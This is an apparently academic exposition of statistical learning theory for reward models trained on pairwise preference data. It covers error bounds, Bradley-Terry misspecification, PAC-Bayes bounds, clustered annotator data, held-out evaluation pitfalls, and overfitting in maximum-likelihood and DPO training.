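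### The four-term theorem

Wills and colleagues combine the bound on $U$ with results on how well neural networks approximate smooth functions. Their models are ReLU networks, which alternate linear maps with setting negative values to zero, and the final scores are clipped at $B$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the network with the lowest empirical risk satisfies

$$\mathcal L_P(\hat f)-\mathcal L^*\le\underbrace{C\,(D_0W_0)^{-4\kappa/d}}_{\text{network approximation}}+\underbrace{\tfrac1{24}\,\mathcal I(f^*)}_{\text{failure of Bradley-Terry}}+\underbrace{8\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal S_B)}_{\text{complexity}}+\underbrace{2M\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

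Here $D_0$ and $W_0$ set the depth and width of the network, $d$ is the number of inputs, $\kappa$ (at most 1) describes how smooth the best score function is, and $C$ is a constant that depends on $d$, $\kappa$, $B$ and the range of the inputs. The term $\mathcal I(f^*)$ measures how far the preferences are from any Bradley-Terry model.

More triples shrink the confidence term, and they also shrink the complexity term if the network class is fixed and its weights are bounded. A larger network shrinks the approximation term but can increase the complexity term, and the theorem doesn't give a network size that balances the two. Neither more data nor a larger network changes $\mathcal I(f^*)$.

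The approximation term falls quickly as $D_0W_0$ grows only when there are few inputs. With $\kappa=1$ and four inputs, doubling $D_0W_0$ halves the term, but with 4,096 inputs, halving it requires multiplying $D_0W_0$ by $2^{1024}$. Language models presumably do better because useful score functions have much more structure than smoothness alone, but the theorem doesn't use that structure.

The confidence term is 0.058 at 95% confidence, with 10,000 triples and scores clipped at 1. We need to relate risk to accuracy to see what this means for rankings.

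### From logistic risk to accuracy

The limit on the accuracy shortfall, $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess risk, comes from comparing the two on a single pair. Let $\eta$ be the true preference probability and $q$ the model's prediction. Ranking the pair the wrong way costs $|2\eta-1|$ in expected accuracy. In that case $q$ and $\eta$ lie on opposite sides of one half, so the cost is at most $2|\eta-q|$. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small, gives

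$$\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,q)\ge2(\eta-q)^2.$$

The cost is therefore at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,q)}$. Averaging over pairs gives the general inequality, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average:

$$\mathrm{Acc}^*-\mathrm{Acc}(f)\le\sqrt{2\,\big(\mathcal L_P(f)-\mathcal L^*\big)}.$$

An excess risk of 0.058 thus permits a shortfall of up to 34 percentage points, before counting the other three terms. Adding 0.080 for the complexity of the linear class raises the limit to 52 points. This is uninformative, because even a model that gives every response the same score is never more than 50 points below the best achievable accuracy. Clipping at 5 rather than 1 raises the confidence term to 0.27, which is enough by itself to make the bound uninformative.

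The bound is loose mainly because it has to cover every case, not because of the square root. If every pair splits judges 67 to 33 and a model ranks all the pairs the wrong way by a tiny margin, its excess risk is 0.059 and its shortfall is 0.34, almost exactly what the inequality allows. The confidence term uses only the range of the loss, though the loss may vary much less in practice, and it has to hold for the worst model in the class.

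Theory of this kind cannot give a useful guarantee for a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons, and the limit of 34 points is not a forecast of a real model's gap. Lowering the limit to 2 points through the confidence term alone would take about 830 million triples, because the limit falls only as $n^{-1/4}$. A developer can measure a particular model's accuracy much better with a held-out test. The theorem is useful for identifying what the error can depend on and which of these factors more data can remove.

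### Preferences that no score can fit

The term $\mathcal I(f^*)$ belongs to the part that data can't remove. Let $f^*(x,y,y')$ be the true log-odds, $\log\big(\eta/(1-\eta)\big)$. If each response had a score, the log-odds would be differences between scores, and going round any three responses $y$, $y'$ and $y''$ they would cancel:

$$f^*(x,y,y')+f^*(x,y',y'')+f^*(x,y'',y)=0.$$

The left-hand side is called the curl. Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl $\mathcal I(f^*)$ as the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently for the same prompt. They prove that $\mathcal I(f^*)$ is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model.

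Suppose three responses, A, B and C, are equally likely, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 1 (a probability of about 0.73). The curl around this cycle is 3 in one direction and $-3$ in the other. Three independent draws are all different with probability 2/9, and otherwise the curl is zero. So $\mathcal I(f^*)=\tfrac29\times9=2$, and the term in the bound is $2/24$, or about 0.083.

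We can also compute the excess risk exactly. As in the earlier cycle, the best scores are all equal, so the model predicts one half for every pair. The divergence is then 0.111 when the two responses differ, which happens in two thirds of draws, so the excess risk is 0.074. More data or a larger network cannot lower it. The upper bound of 0.083 is quite tight here. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which holds when no probability is too close to 0 or 1. With scores clipped at 1, this bound is only 0.005, but it does prove that the minimum excess risk is above zero.

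The term in the bound can be positive even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with log-odds of 1. The ranking is consistent, but scores that fit the first two comparisons would predict log-odds of 2 for A against C, not 1. The curl has magnitude 1, and the term is 0.009, a ninth of its value for the cycle.

Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks in a simulation that shows the two kinds of error side by side. They used the same 16 items as prompts and responses, and averaged each result over five runs.

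| Training triples | Average error in predicted probability, Bradley-Terry holds | Average error, Bradley-Terry fails |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 512 | 0.069 | 0.100 |
| 2,048 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 32,768 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The values in both columns fall, but the difference between them stays between 0.031 and 0.043. The typical distance of the learned scores from the best-fitting ones fell from 0.24 to 0.10 when Bradley-Terry held and from 0.25 to 0.07 when it didn't. Checking only whether the scores had converged would not have revealed the misspecification.

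Even in the favourable column, a thousand times more data reduced the error only by a factor of 2.5. This is slow progress on an easy problem, since these networks had just 256 prompt-response pairs to learn. However, part of the remaining error may come from the optimiser.

### Faster rates when preferences are clear

The square-root inequality is tight when many pairs are close to evenly split, so ruling out such pairs improves it. If a wrongly ranked pair has $|2\eta-1|=c$, its divergence is at least $c^2/2$, and the accuracy lost on it is at most $2/c$ times the divergence. If every pair splits judges at least 90 to 10, then $c$ is at least 0.8 and the total shortfall is at most 2.5 times the excess risk. With an excess risk of 0.058, the shortfall is then at most 14 points rather than 34, and the confidence term falls to the level needed for a 2-point shortfall at about 520,000 triples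 rather than 830 million.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, use a weaker version of this assumption, called a margin condition. They consider a fixed set of responses and limit how often the best one is nearly tied with a rival. The share of prompts where the best response's winning probability is within $t$ of one half must be at most a constant times $t^{\tau/(1-\tau)}$. When $\tau$ is near 0, the condition restricts very little, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, near-ties disappear.

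They bound the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated score. For a deep ReLU network of suitable size, and ignoring logarithms, the main term of the bound shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{\kappa}{(d+2\kappa)(3-2\tau)}}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is roughly the number of derivatives the true reward has, and it can exceed 1. With ten inputs and $\kappa=2$, halving the bound takes about 2.1 million times as much data when $\tau$ is 0, and this factor falls towards 128 as $\tau$ approaches 1. The result also requires all the responses to appear in the comparisons often enough.

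Having many inputs remains a problem even when preferences are clear. With 4,096 inputs, the factor of 128 becomes $2^{2050}$. Real preferences may also be unclear. In MultiPref, the two experts who judged each item disagreed on half of the items, which would be strange if most comparisons had an obvious winner.

Luo and colleagues ran experiments on simulated preferences with ten inputs, two responses and 16,384 training comparisons. They varied network width from 4 to 4,096 and depth from 3 to 13. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, as expected from the trade-off between approximation and complexity, but a broad range of sizes came close to the minimum.

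In another test, they made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous by redrawing their preference probabilities at random between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret on clean test data increased with the share of ambiguous comparisons. This is weaker support for the margin condition than it looks, because the redrawn probabilities had no connection to the true reward. The ambiguous comparisons were uninformative as well as close, so the model in effect had fewer useful labels.

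A test by Pukdee and colleagues isolates the margin better. They kept the true ranking of the 16 responses for each prompt but spaced the scores evenly, which made the smallest difference between scores as large as possible. Networks trained on the evenly spaced scores ranked more pairs correctly, particularly the pairs whose scores had originally been closest. This advantage shrank as the number of triples grew.

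### PAC-Bayes bounds

A different way to avoid paying for the whole class is to decide in advance which models are more plausible. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") start from a prior $\Pi$, a distribution over models fixed before seeing the data. Training then produces a posterior $Q$, another distribution over models, and the bound depends on how far $Q$ has moved from $\Pi$. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, apply a standard version to process reward models, which score the steps of a chain of reasoning. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

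$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\big[\mathcal L_P(f)\big]\le\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\big[\mathcal L_{P_n}(f)\big]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)+\log(n/\alpha)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Their models learn from steps labelled good or bad, but the inequality holds for any loss in this range, including the share of pairs a model ranks wrongly.

For a single trained model $\hat f$, Song and colleagues replace the KL term with $\log(1/\Pi(\hat f))$. This works only if the prior gives that exact model a positive probability. A Gaussian prior over real-valued weights gives every model probability zero, so the bound is infinite. Storing the weights at finite precision avoids this problem, but a uniform prior over all settings gives the counting bound again, which is too large to be useful for 7 billion parameters.

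A better prior favours models that are easy to describe. If the change from the starting model fits into 1,000 bits, roughly sixty 16-bit numbers, a prior that spreads its weight evenly over such changes gives a penalty of 0.19 with 10,000 triples and 0.06 with 100,000. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this approach to models trained on tasks with checkable answers. It treats the trained model as the pretrained one plus an update, which it compresses to as few parameters as possible. The approach doesn't depend on checkable answers, so it seems promising for getting meaningful bounds for reward models too, provided the compressed model still ranks pairs well. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a PAC-Bayes bound for policies.

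Some PAC-Bayes bounds are uninformative. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that infers hidden features of each prompt and response before scoring them. Its bound on the share of misranked pairs sums a KL divergence for each of the $n$ training triples and divides the total by $2n-1$. If the average divergence per triple is $k$, the penalty approaches $\sqrt{k/2}$ instead of zero as $n$ grows. With $k=0.1$, the penalty is 0.23 at 10,000 triples and never falls below 0.22.

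The bound can never show, at any sample size, that the model does better than random guessing. Under their prior, the winner's features and the loser's have the same distribution, so the model misranks at least half of all pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of $k$ can lower the training error to no lower than $\tfrac12-\sqrt{k/2}$. The penalty is at least $\sqrt{k/2}$, so adding it makes the bound at least one half. In their experiments, the method did raise accuracy on a cleaned subset of the UltraFeedback dataset from 89.0% to 92.4%, but the theorem does not support that result.

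### Does a low risk guarantee correct rankings?

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the usual losses give vacuous guarantees for restricted model classes such as neural networks. This is compatible with the calibration inequality, which holds for every predictor, because the two results measure excess risk relative to different baselines.

Suppose every judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, but the two responses are so similar that no model in the class can give them a margin larger than 0.01 in either direction. The best model in the class has a margin of 0.01 and a loss of 0.688, and it always ranks the pair correctly. A model with a margin of $-0.01$ always ranks the pair wrongly, but its loss is 0.698, just 0.010 higher. Making the responses more similar shrinks this difference in loss towards zero, while the difference in accuracy stays at 100 percentage points. A loss close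 to that of the best model in the class therefore does not by itself guarantee accurate ranking.

Wills and colleagues instead measure excess risk relative to the best unrestricted predictor, whose loss on a unanimous pair can be made arbitrarily close to zero. By this measure, the bad model's excess risk is 0.698, and the calibration inequality allows any shortfall. Both theorems are correct. In a split of the excess risk like that of Wills and colleagues, the problem would appear as approximation error, because the model class can't represent a strong preference between these responses.

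A misranked or tied pair has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so the share of such pairs is at most the population risk divided by 0.693. For example, a model with a population risk of 0.2 misranks at most 29% of comparisons, whatever its model class. The ranking error therefore can't stay high if the loss itself reaches zero. The abstract of *Mind the Gap* says that it may, which goes further than the paper's theorem.

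The objection also does not apply when Bradley-Terry holds and the class contains the true score. The best model in the class is then the best predictor overall, so the two starting points coincide and the calibration inequality applies in full. The objection does matter when the model is misspecified. In the three-response cycle, the scores with the lowest logistic risk are all equal, which gives 50% accuracy on pairs of different responses. Scores that rank A over B over C order two of the three pairs correctly and give 57.7% accuracy. So minimising the logistic loss within the class doesn't find its most accurate model, even with unlimited data.

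It is less clear how well Mohri and Zhong's assumptions fit real networks. They require that there are some pairs that every model in the class scores almost equally, and that for any pair some model gets the order right. Both can't hold if we are free to multiply a model's scores by any constant, because a large enough constant would turn a slight difference in scores into a wide one. The theorem therefore suits networks with limited weights. One of their experiments suggests that this limit may not keep the scores close in practice. On 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, ordinary DPO reached a margin of about 1.7, so the language model could tell the responses apart quite well.

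The proposed remedy is to subtract a target $\gamma$ from the margin before computing the loss, so that a model has to rank the winner higher by a clear amount. The new guarantee has an extra term, the margin approximation gap, to account for classes that can't reach the target. In the example with a maximum margin of 0.01, a target of 2 makes this term 0.996, so the new guarantee is as uninformative as the old one. The gap can also be large when judges disagree. On a pair split 70 to 30, the same target gives a gap of 0.49 even for an unrestricted class, although ranking the pair wrongly adds only 0.40 to the error. A larger target lowers the gap towards 0.30.

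The method did better in practice than this would suggest. Mohri and Zhong made the target proportional to how different the two responses are in meaning, and trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on test pairs with clearly different responses rose from 76.6% with DPO to 79.0%, and accuracy on the most ambiguous fifth rose from 59.0% to 70.0%. They argue that the target is smaller for near-synonyms, which keeps the model from learning spurious differences between them. But in the test on nearly identical pairs, the new method ended with a margin of about 6.3, far larger than DPO's, which doesn't fit that explanation.

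## Comparisons that share prompts or annotators

The bounds above assume $n$ independent triples. In practice, triples come in clusters, such as the pairs formed from one prompt or the hundreds of labels given by one annotator. Triples in the same cluster partly repeat each other, so their average is a noisier estimate of the population average than the average of the same number of independent triples. The effective sample size is the number of independent triples whose average would have the same variance.

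### Rankings turned into triples

Reading a prompt takes time, so developers often ask an annotator to rank $K$ responses to it at once. The ranking yields $K(K-1)/2$ triples, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Each response appears in $K-1$ of them.

The 36 triples produced by ranking nine responses can't vary freely. If the annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the triple in which A beats C follows automatically. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent binary choices could carry 36 bits.

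To see the effect on accuracy, take a reward model whose scores have nothing to do with the annotator's order. It gets half the pairs right on average. Over one ranking, the variance of its accuracy is $(2K+5)/(18K(K-1))$, which follows from a standard formula for Kendall's rank correlation. A single pair has variance $1/4$, so the ranking is worth

$$\frac{9K(K-1)}{2(2K+5)}$$

independent pairs. That is 4.2 for four responses and 14.1 for nine. Real rankings are probably worth less, because a model finds some prompts harder than others, and this links the pairs further.

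*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes a reward-model dataset with 33,000 training prompts. Labellers ranked between $K = 4$ and $K = 9$ responses to each prompt. When the team shuffled all the triples into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They reasoned that each response could contribute to $K-1$ separate gradient updates, so one pass over the triples amounted to as many as eight passes over the responses.

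They responded by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one element of a training batch, with loss

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\big(1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}\big).$$

The model now scored each response only once, so nine responses took nine forward passes instead of 36. It stopped overfitting, and its validation accuracy and loss improved considerably.

Batching adds no information. If every prompt has the same $K$, batching leaves the empirical risk unchanged and affects only how it is optimised. If $K$ varies, dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs also changes the empirical distribution. A prompt with nine responses has six times the weight of a prompt with four in the shuffled list, but the same weight in the batched version. The improvement may therefore have had two causes, the change in optimisation and the change in weighting.

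Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, instead attribute the overfitting to how the logistic loss behaves on pairs with very few labels, and propose soft labels as a remedy. The two explanations are compatible, since the loss could lead to a bad solution and repeated updates could make the model reach it sooner.

A more recent dataset shows a similar effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate five AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. When the training data included pairs whose order followed from other pairs, training accuracy approached 90% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. When they kept only the pairs of neighbours in each ranking, four out of ten, the two accuracies were close, and test accuracy was about 61%. Most of the narrowing seems to have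 come from lower training accuracy. Neighbours also have the closest ratings, so dropping the other pairs left a harder set of comparisons.

Many current datasets avoid the problem by taking only one pair from each prompt. Lambert describes how UltraFeedback pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. However, conversations can still produce clusters, because developers often make each turn a separate training prompt.

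Training for one pass is still the usual precaution, but it is no longer universal. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, came with reward models that its developers trained. Eight of the best 18 were trained for two passes, and several models trained for more than one pass also worked well as rewards for PPO. Whether a reward model overfits after one pass therefore depends on the dataset and training settings. Keeping related comparisons in the same batch seems harmless in itself. The loss in *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strong preferences are, requires such batches, which had little effect on performance.

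### Many comparisons from few annotators

Annotators create larger clusters than prompts do. Suppose $m$ annotators, drawn independently from the population, each judge $b$ comparisons, so that $n=mb$. For a fixed model with a loss between 0 and 1, let $V_{\text{between}}$ be the variance of the average loss from one annotator to another, and $V_{\text{within}}$ the average variance of the loss within one annotator's comparisons. Then

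$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathcal L_{P_n}(f)\big)=\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{m}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{mb}.$$

More comparisons per annotator shrink only the second term. Barreto and colleagues turn this into a bound on the gap. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, and with $g=\log(2/\alpha)$,

$$\big|\mathcal L_P(f)-\mathcal L_{P_n}(f)\big|\le\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{b}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right].$$

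As $b$ grows with $m$ fixed, the bound approaches a positive constant. As $m$ grows, the bound falls to zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$, even if each annotator judges only one pair. For a model chosen from a class, $g$ also includes the logarithm of the class size, but the annotator terms stay in the same place.

If 50 annotators each make 100 comparisons, and the loss has variance 0.05 between annotators and 0.20 within them, the average loss has variance $0.05/50+0.20/5{,}000$, or 0.00104. The loss on a single comparison from a random annotator has variance 0.25, so the average over these 5,000 comparisons is as precise as an average over $0.25/0.00104$, or about 240, independent ones. The table compares this with other ways of collecting the data.

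| Annotators | Comparisons each | Total | Effective sample size | Bound on the gap at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 240 | 0.116 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 249 | 0.114 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,786 | 0.035 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.019 |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same 50 annotators adds the equivalent of nine independent comparisons. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different annotator, though recruiting and training that many people may cost more than the improvement is worth.

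A shorter formula gives the same sample sizes. Let $\rho$ be the between-annotator share of the total variance, which is 0.2 in the example. Then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(b-1)\rho},$$

and with $m$ annotators it can never exceed $m/\rho$. Bao and colleagues use this formula for scientific studies with correlated errors. At a correlation of 0.2, a million studies of one question are worth five.

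The variance of 0.05 in the example is large, because it means the model's average loss varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 5 points and the same total variance, the original 5,000 comparisons would be equivalent to about 2,500 independent ones. These variances are for a particular model's loss, so the effective sample size depends on the model as well as the list of comparisons.

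Even a small $\rho$ can change which of two datasets is more informative. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses a version of PRISM with 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, and a subset of the Community dataset with 137,000 pairs from about 770 users. If the users in each dataset contributed equally and $\rho$ were 0.01, PRISM would be worth about 41,000 independent pairs and Community about 49,000. If $\rho$ were 0.05, PRISM would be worth about 19,000 and Community about 14,000.

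Barreto and colleagues used synthetic annotators to test the effect of adding more annotators. Each synthetic annotator liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length. The team's reward model, which adapts to a new user from a few examples, predicted the preferences of 500 unseen users better when more annotators had labelled the training set.

Adding similar annotators does not correct for an unrepresentative group. The InstructGPT labellers were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Hiring 400 similar people would have reduced sampling error but would not have made the group more representative of users elsewhere.

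### Several labels for one pair

Developers can also have several annotators label the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses the share $p$ of $J$ annotators who prefer the first response as a target, and measures a model's squared error against it. If the model predicts $\hat p$ and the true preference probability is $\eta$, then on average over the labels

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big]=(\hat p-\eta)^2+\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{J}.$$

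The cross term vanishes because $p$ equals $\eta$ on average. The last term is label noise, which is the same for every model, so with enough pairs the model with the lowest measured error is still the best. For a pair that splits annotators 70 to 30, the noise is 0.21 with one label and 0.053 with four.

With only one label per pair, we can't tell label noise from the model's error. Two labels per pair let us estimate the average noise, because two independent annotators disagree with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If we ignore ties, the average of $\eta(1-\eta)$ was therefore 0.137, which is the amount that noise in a single label would add to the squared error.

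The agreement rate also gives a range for the best possible accuracy. If every pair were equally difficult, agreement of 72.6% would mean that 84% of annotators chose the majority answer on each pair, and a perfect model would reach 84% accuracy. Agreement would be the same if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, but then no model could exceed 73%. Two labels per pair can't distinguish these cases. With four labels per pair, the votes would split evenly on 11% of pairs in the first case and 21% in the second.

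More labels per pair usually mean fewer pairs. The calculation for annotators applies here, with pairs as the clusters, so for a fixed number of labels, one label per pair gives the most precise estimate of a model's risk. The generalisation bound in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* shrinks as the number of pairs grows but doesn't improve with extra labels on each. The experiment by Li and colleagues, in which one label per prompt worked better than ten, is weak evidence for the same approach.

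Repeated labels make more sense when new pairs are expensive. Suppose the variance is 0.05 between pairs and 0.20 within them. For a fixed budget, two labels per pair give the most precise estimate if preparing a pair costs as much as one label, and four are best if it costs as much as four labels.

Multiple labels per pair are also necessary when the goal is to model disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* used four datasets that averaged 3.5 to 10 labels per pair, though the dataset with 10 took its labels from reward models rather than people. On held-out prompts, mixtures of two to four reward models matched the share of labels favouring each response more closely than any single model that always picks one side could.

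### Held-out data as an estimate of population risk

A developer who sets some comparisons aside can estimate a trained model's population risk or accuracy directly. If a reward model ranks 75% of 2,000 independent held-out pairs correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{2{,}000}}=0.0097,$$

and the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times this on either side, or about 1.9 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality would give 3.0 points, because it allows for the largest variance an accuracy can have.

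The interval is too narrow if the test pairs are clustered. With 20 annotators judging 100 pairs each and $\rho=0.05$, the 2,000 pairs give about as much information as 336 independent pairs, and the margin grows to 4.6 points. We can estimate the margin without knowing $\rho$ by resampling whole clusters. We draw as many annotators as the test set has, with replacement, and recompute the accuracy on all of their pairs. We repeat this many times and estimate the margin from the spread of the accuracies. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) tests models that score several responses to the same prompt, and resamples whole prompts to compare two models.

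The meaning of the estimate depends on how the developer split the data.

| Unit assigned to training or test | What test pairs may share with training | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | Prompt, responses and annotator | New pairs among responses already seen |
| Prompt | Annotator | New prompts, same annotators |
| Annotator | Prompt and responses | New annotators |

Splitting by triple can make a useless model look good. Suppose annotators rank five responses per prompt, and the developer holds out one random pair from each ranking. If the held-out pair is one of the six that are not neighbours in the ranking, its order follows from the remaining triples. A model that only memorises the order of the training responses gets all of these pairs right and guesses half of the four neighbouring pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. On new prompts it would get 50%. With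 $K$ responses per prompt, its test accuracy is $1-1/K$, which is 89% for nine responses.

Splitting by prompt removes this problem but leaves the same annotators in the training and test sets. The measured accuracy then includes any benefit from learning those annotators' tastes. That is appropriate if the product's future users are the annotators themselves, but otherwise the estimate is likely to be too high.

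The InstructGPT team measured how much less accurate reward models are on new labellers. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, using three random seeds for each held-out group. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group and 72.4% on labellers from the training groups. This 2.8-point drop is small, but all the labellers had passed the same screening test, so the drop may be larger in a less uniform population. The team split the main dataset by the customer who submitted each prompt, which tests generalisation to new customers' prompts rather than to new labellers.

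An average over unseen annotators can hide larger drops in some groups. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 random subsets of PRISM and of Community, splitting by user so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. For each pair, they compared the average probability the model gave the recorded winner when the pair was in the training data and when it was held out. The difference, in effect a generalisation gap for a single pair, was small for most pairs and rarely large.

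In Community, however, performance on unseen pairs fell sharply for users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, but almost all of them came from a second round of recruitment aimed at people with less education. Most likely, the model learned something specific to this group from the prompts and choices of the members it saw, and this did not carry over to other members.

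Some models are designed for new annotators. Barreto and colleagues gave their model ten labelled comparisons from each of 500 synthetic users, and it predicted those users' other preferences with about 70% accuracy. This figure isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 69.6%, because InstructGPT's reward model received no examples from the new labellers and the synthetic users' tastes followed a simple formula.

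None of these splits changes the kinds of responses compared in the test set, so held-out accuracy can still poorly predict accuracy under a different distribution.

### Choosing a checkpoint and finding duplicates

Developers often save several checkpoints during training and keep the one with the best held-out score, which biases that score upwards. Suppose ten models all have a population accuracy of 75%, and their errors on the 2,000 test pairs are independent. On average, the best of the ten will score about 76.5%, and the best of 80 such models will score about 77.3%.

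Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias. If the sampling errors of ten checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, the expected excess falls from 1.5 points to about 0.5. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, the best base model's test accuracy peaked at 61.5% and settled at about 61.0%. Reporting the peak could have overstated the model's accuracy by half a point, although the checkpoint at the peak may have been slightly better. They chose among 80 combinations of settings using a separate validation set, which keeps that choice from biasing the test score.

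The same bias can affect a trained policy's scores. *RewardBench 2* reports the best intermediate checkpoint over a range of settings for each reward model used in PPO. This is reasonable for showing what a reward model can achieve, but the scores are probably somewhat higher than a fresh evaluation of the same checkpoints would give. The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint on a validation set and evaluate it once on a separate test set.

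Near-duplicates of training prompts bias measured accuracy upward, and a third set does not remove this bias if it contains them too. Suppose a model is 72% accurate on new prompts but 95% accurate on near-duplicates. If near-duplicates make up 10% of the test set, the measured accuracy is 74.3%. A larger test set with the same share of near-duplicates reduces the variance of this estimate but not its 2.3-point bias.

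To reduce duplicates, the InstructGPT team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and allowed at most 200 prompts per customer. Comparing openings catches reused templates but would miss a paraphrase. Overlap can also come from a model's earlier training. *Equal Ranking Quality* left UltraFeedback out of one comparison because PairRM, one of the reward models tested, had been trained on the test data.

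In a conversation, one turn can reveal the label of another. Lambert notes that when annotators compare responses at every turn, the conversation normally continues with the chosen response. The second turn's prompt therefore contains the response chosen in the first. If the second turn is in the training set and the first is in the test set, the model has already seen the chosen response as part of a prompt, but not the rejected one. Keeping all turns of a conversation on the same side of the split prevents this.

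## What happens when the empirical loss is fully minimised

If all the labels for a pair agree, fully minimising the logistic loss on that pair would require an infinite margin between the two scores. If the pair is rare, the resulting error will have little effect on a held-out test result, but the behaviour of a policy trained on the fitted scores can depend entirely on it.

### One wrong label in 1,001

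Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem using one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, so A beats either of the others with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73. The list contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C.

A wins about 731 of its comparisons with B, so the fitted difference between them is close to the true value of 1. With probability 0.27, however, C wins its only comparison with A. The empirical loss is then lowest when C's score is infinitely higher than A's. The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference odds of C against A by $e^{(\hat r_C-\hat r_A)/\beta}$, which is infinite for any $\beta$. The policy therefore always produces C, and its true reward is 0.

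If A wins the single comparison, the difference goes to plus infinity. This does no harm to the policy, which stops producing C. But with more rare responses, a harmless outcome is unlikely. If ten responses with a true reward of 0 are each compared with A once, the chance that at least one of them wins is $1-0.73^{10}$, or about 96%.

### An unbounded loss and a consistent estimator

Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For every list size $n$ above 500, there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted model's population loss exceeds the minimum by more than any constant. In their construction, each comparison is between A and C with probability $1/n$ and between A and B otherwise. About 37% of lists contain exactly one comparison with C, and C wins it 27% of the time, so C appears once and wins with probability just under 0.10.

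The true probability of an unbounded loss is higher. Some judges favour A and others favour C, so an infinite margin in either direction makes the population loss infinite. This happens whenever the list compares A with C at least once and the same response wins every time, as it does in about 51% of lists.

Maximum likelihood is consistent when the comparison distribution is fixed, meaning that the fitted scores converge to the true ones as $n$ grows. The theorem doesn't contradict this standard result, because in the theorem the probability of comparing A with C shrinks as $1/n$, which keeps the expected number of such comparisons at one. If we fix that probability at 1/1,000 instead, the chance of an infinite margin falls from 51% with 1,000 triples to 7% with 10,000 and about 2 in a trillion with 100,000.

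Preference data for language models are closer to the theorem's setting. Enlarging the dataset mostly adds new responses, so the number of labels per pair stays near one.

The population loss can grow without bound, but it grows slowly with the margin because the pair has so little weight. With 1,001 triples, ranking C above A by a margin of 10 adds about 0.007 to the loss, and adding 1 would take a margin of nearly 1,400. The policy wrongly favours C at a much smaller margin, a few multiples of $\beta$.

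### The same problem in DPO

Fisch and colleagues prove a related result for DPO. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own free parameter. The lowest possible DPO loss is then zero, and a policy reaches it exactly when it gives every loser probability zero and every winner a probability above zero, however small.

Suppose the list holds one pair, and the reference policy gives the winner a probability of 0.3, the loser 0.2 and all other responses 0.5. A policy that gives the winner a probability of 1 has zero loss, but so does one that gives the winner 0.001 and the other responses 0.999. Training may therefore move nearly all the probability to responses that no judge saw.

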